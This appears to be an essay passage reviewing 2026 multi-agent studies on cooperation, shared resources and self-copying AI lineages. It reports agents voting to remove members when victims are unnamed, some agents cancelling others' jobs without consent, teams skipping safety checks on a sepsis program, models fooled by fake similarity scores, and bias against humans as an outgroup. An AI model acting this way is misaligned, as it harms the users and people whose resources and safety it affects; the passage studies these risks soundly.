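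| What the lake can support | No laws | Laws the agents wrote |
|---|---|---|
| More than all five need | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough for five, if they save early | 5% | 5% |
| Eventually only four | 0% | 2.5% |

Rehm made so many comparisons that even the improvement in the first row could be chance. In the last case, the group had to reduce its numbers or let someone starve, which is the choice a limit on copying is meant to prevent. The agents often proposed removing a member, but they passed the law less than 2% of the time when a preview of it named the victim. Letting the models reason at length raised survival without starvation to 27.5%, always by removing members. Starting with savings had the same effect on survival, mostly by letting all five members live.

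Rehm then tested one removal law, changing only the preview that voters saw. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen in some later crisis. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had noticed it. A rule that cut humans off from resources in a future shortage might win support in the same way, even among agents that would refuse to starve a particular person today.

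The agents were also inconsistent about accepting their own removal. When the lake could not feed everyone, 91% accepted it after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after a sentence about self-interest. Members of Shulman's superorganisms, by contrast, would accept deletion consistently. "Deletion" here also only ends a role in a game.

### One agent for everyone, or one each?

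*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether a group does better when one agent serves every user or when each user has a separate agent. It covers 77 scenarios in four settings. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers compete to get their changes into a software release before a deadline. The third is a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient means moving someone else's appointment. Each cell below gives the figure for Claude Opus 5 first, then Claude Sonnet 5.

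| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Software release | Value of included changes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

The fourth setting involves group meals and trips, where one user makes a special request. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team did. In all these comparisons, the separate agents could message each other. Without messages, the teams sharing a computing budget achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible value.

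Some of the gap came from agents doing nothing. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents interfered with others by cancelling or shrinking their jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, but a higher total doesn't compensate the agents whose jobs were cancelled.

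Poor communication explained much of the rest. In the meal and trip scenarios, the agent placing the order had almost always been sent the special request, but had it in view only about half to two thirds of the time. Blocking orders until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% for trying again. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent. Better software could fix failures like these, but it is less clear what would replace a team leader among rivals. Adding a leader with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first helped computing teams of 4 and 8 beat the single agent, but not teams of 16. Independent lineages would first have to agree on who led.

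### When nobody is responsible

Agents can neglect a shared goal even when they gain nothing by doing so. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and nine-agent teams to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but could not do both.

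With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, programs written by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than programs written by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. More capable models therefore did not reliably make teams safer or less safe.

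Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the missed cases or try to fix them. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

The obvious remedies mostly failed. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before work began.

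These agents saved nothing by leaving the problem to others, unlike the lineages in the ten-lineage game. Digital minds that all wanted humans to survive might still let supplies fail if none of them was specifically responsible for checking.

### Do copies cooperate better?

GovSim already tests copies to some extent, because all five agents run on the same model, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) confirms. Sharing a model does not guarantee restraint, but the agents might behave differently if they knew they shared one.

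Suppose two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But suppose a player who is thinking of defecting believes the other will switch too with probability b. Defecting is then worth

$$b \times 1 + (1-b)\times 3 = 3-2b$$

which is less than the 2 points from cooperating whenever b is above one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since neither player's choice causes the other's.

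*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested nine models by telling them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching over fully between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of games when similarity was 80%, and it never cooperated at the highest scores. Similarity had a much weaker effect with more than two players, which seriously limits its use for any agreement among many lineages. Some models also cooperated because of a similarity score based on coin tosses, so a dishonest agent might win their trust with a made-up score.

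Other results are less consistent. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models divide 10 points a round between themselves and a common pool. Falsely telling some models that their opponent was the same model changed contributions by up to 4 points, but the direction depended on their instructions. Most models told to value the common good contributed less, while those told to be selfish contributed more. In games among four real copies, Claude Sonnet 4, when instructed to value the common good, contributed up to 2.5 points more if it was told it was playing copies. GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

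Agents that think alike can also waste resources. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one job left and chose between two servers, one that could handle six jobs and one that could handle two. After learning that the larger server was working again, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose it in all 24 groups, so each group completed six jobs instead of eight. Giving each agent a different number, without explaining what it meant, helped agents running two other models spread out. Copies of a model may easily agree on a goal but still need some way to take different roles.

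Cooperation among AI copies would help humans only if the copies also cooperated with humans. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) splits 64 agents into two groups and asks them to allocate rewards. In one version, the agents believe that the other group is entirely human. The study describes a bias that depends on this belief, but allocating points in an experiment is very different from allocating farmland.

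### What if the winners multiply?

None of the agents in these games can use its gains to copy itself. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing agents that can. It had six models play four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player gains by defecting. It then simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common. In the table, 0% is the result if everyone defects and 100% is the result if everyone cooperates.

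| Rules | Models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One game, no further rules | 7% | 2% |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Players can let a mediator choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Players can sign binding contracts | 80% | 100% |

Letting players see each other's past behaviour with other partners worked less well, at 23% to 32%. Tewolde and colleagues did not simulate selection for it.

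This is the most encouraging result for an agreement among digital minds. Competition eliminated cooperators when nothing protected them, but favoured them when the rules rewarded cooperation. But the simulation chose among six existing models, so it could not produce the slightly more selfish variants that take over in Ely and Szentes's model. The contracts were also enforced automatically, and rival lineages would find enforcement the hardest part of an agreement.

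The players also all had something to offer each other. Humans whose work was worth less than their food would not, and the agents could reach 100% cooperation in such a game while leaving those humans out. A closer test would add a sixth participant to the GovSim lake who needed fish to survive but could not catch any, and let the other five spend surplus fish on copies of themselves. It would have to run for hundreds of rounds instead of 12, since a small advantage in copying takes time to matter, and give the agents goals that a single sentence in the prompt could not reverse. Today's agents mostly pursue whatever goal a user or researcher gives them, so their restraint in a short game is weak evidence about minds that keep their own earnings and need them to survive.
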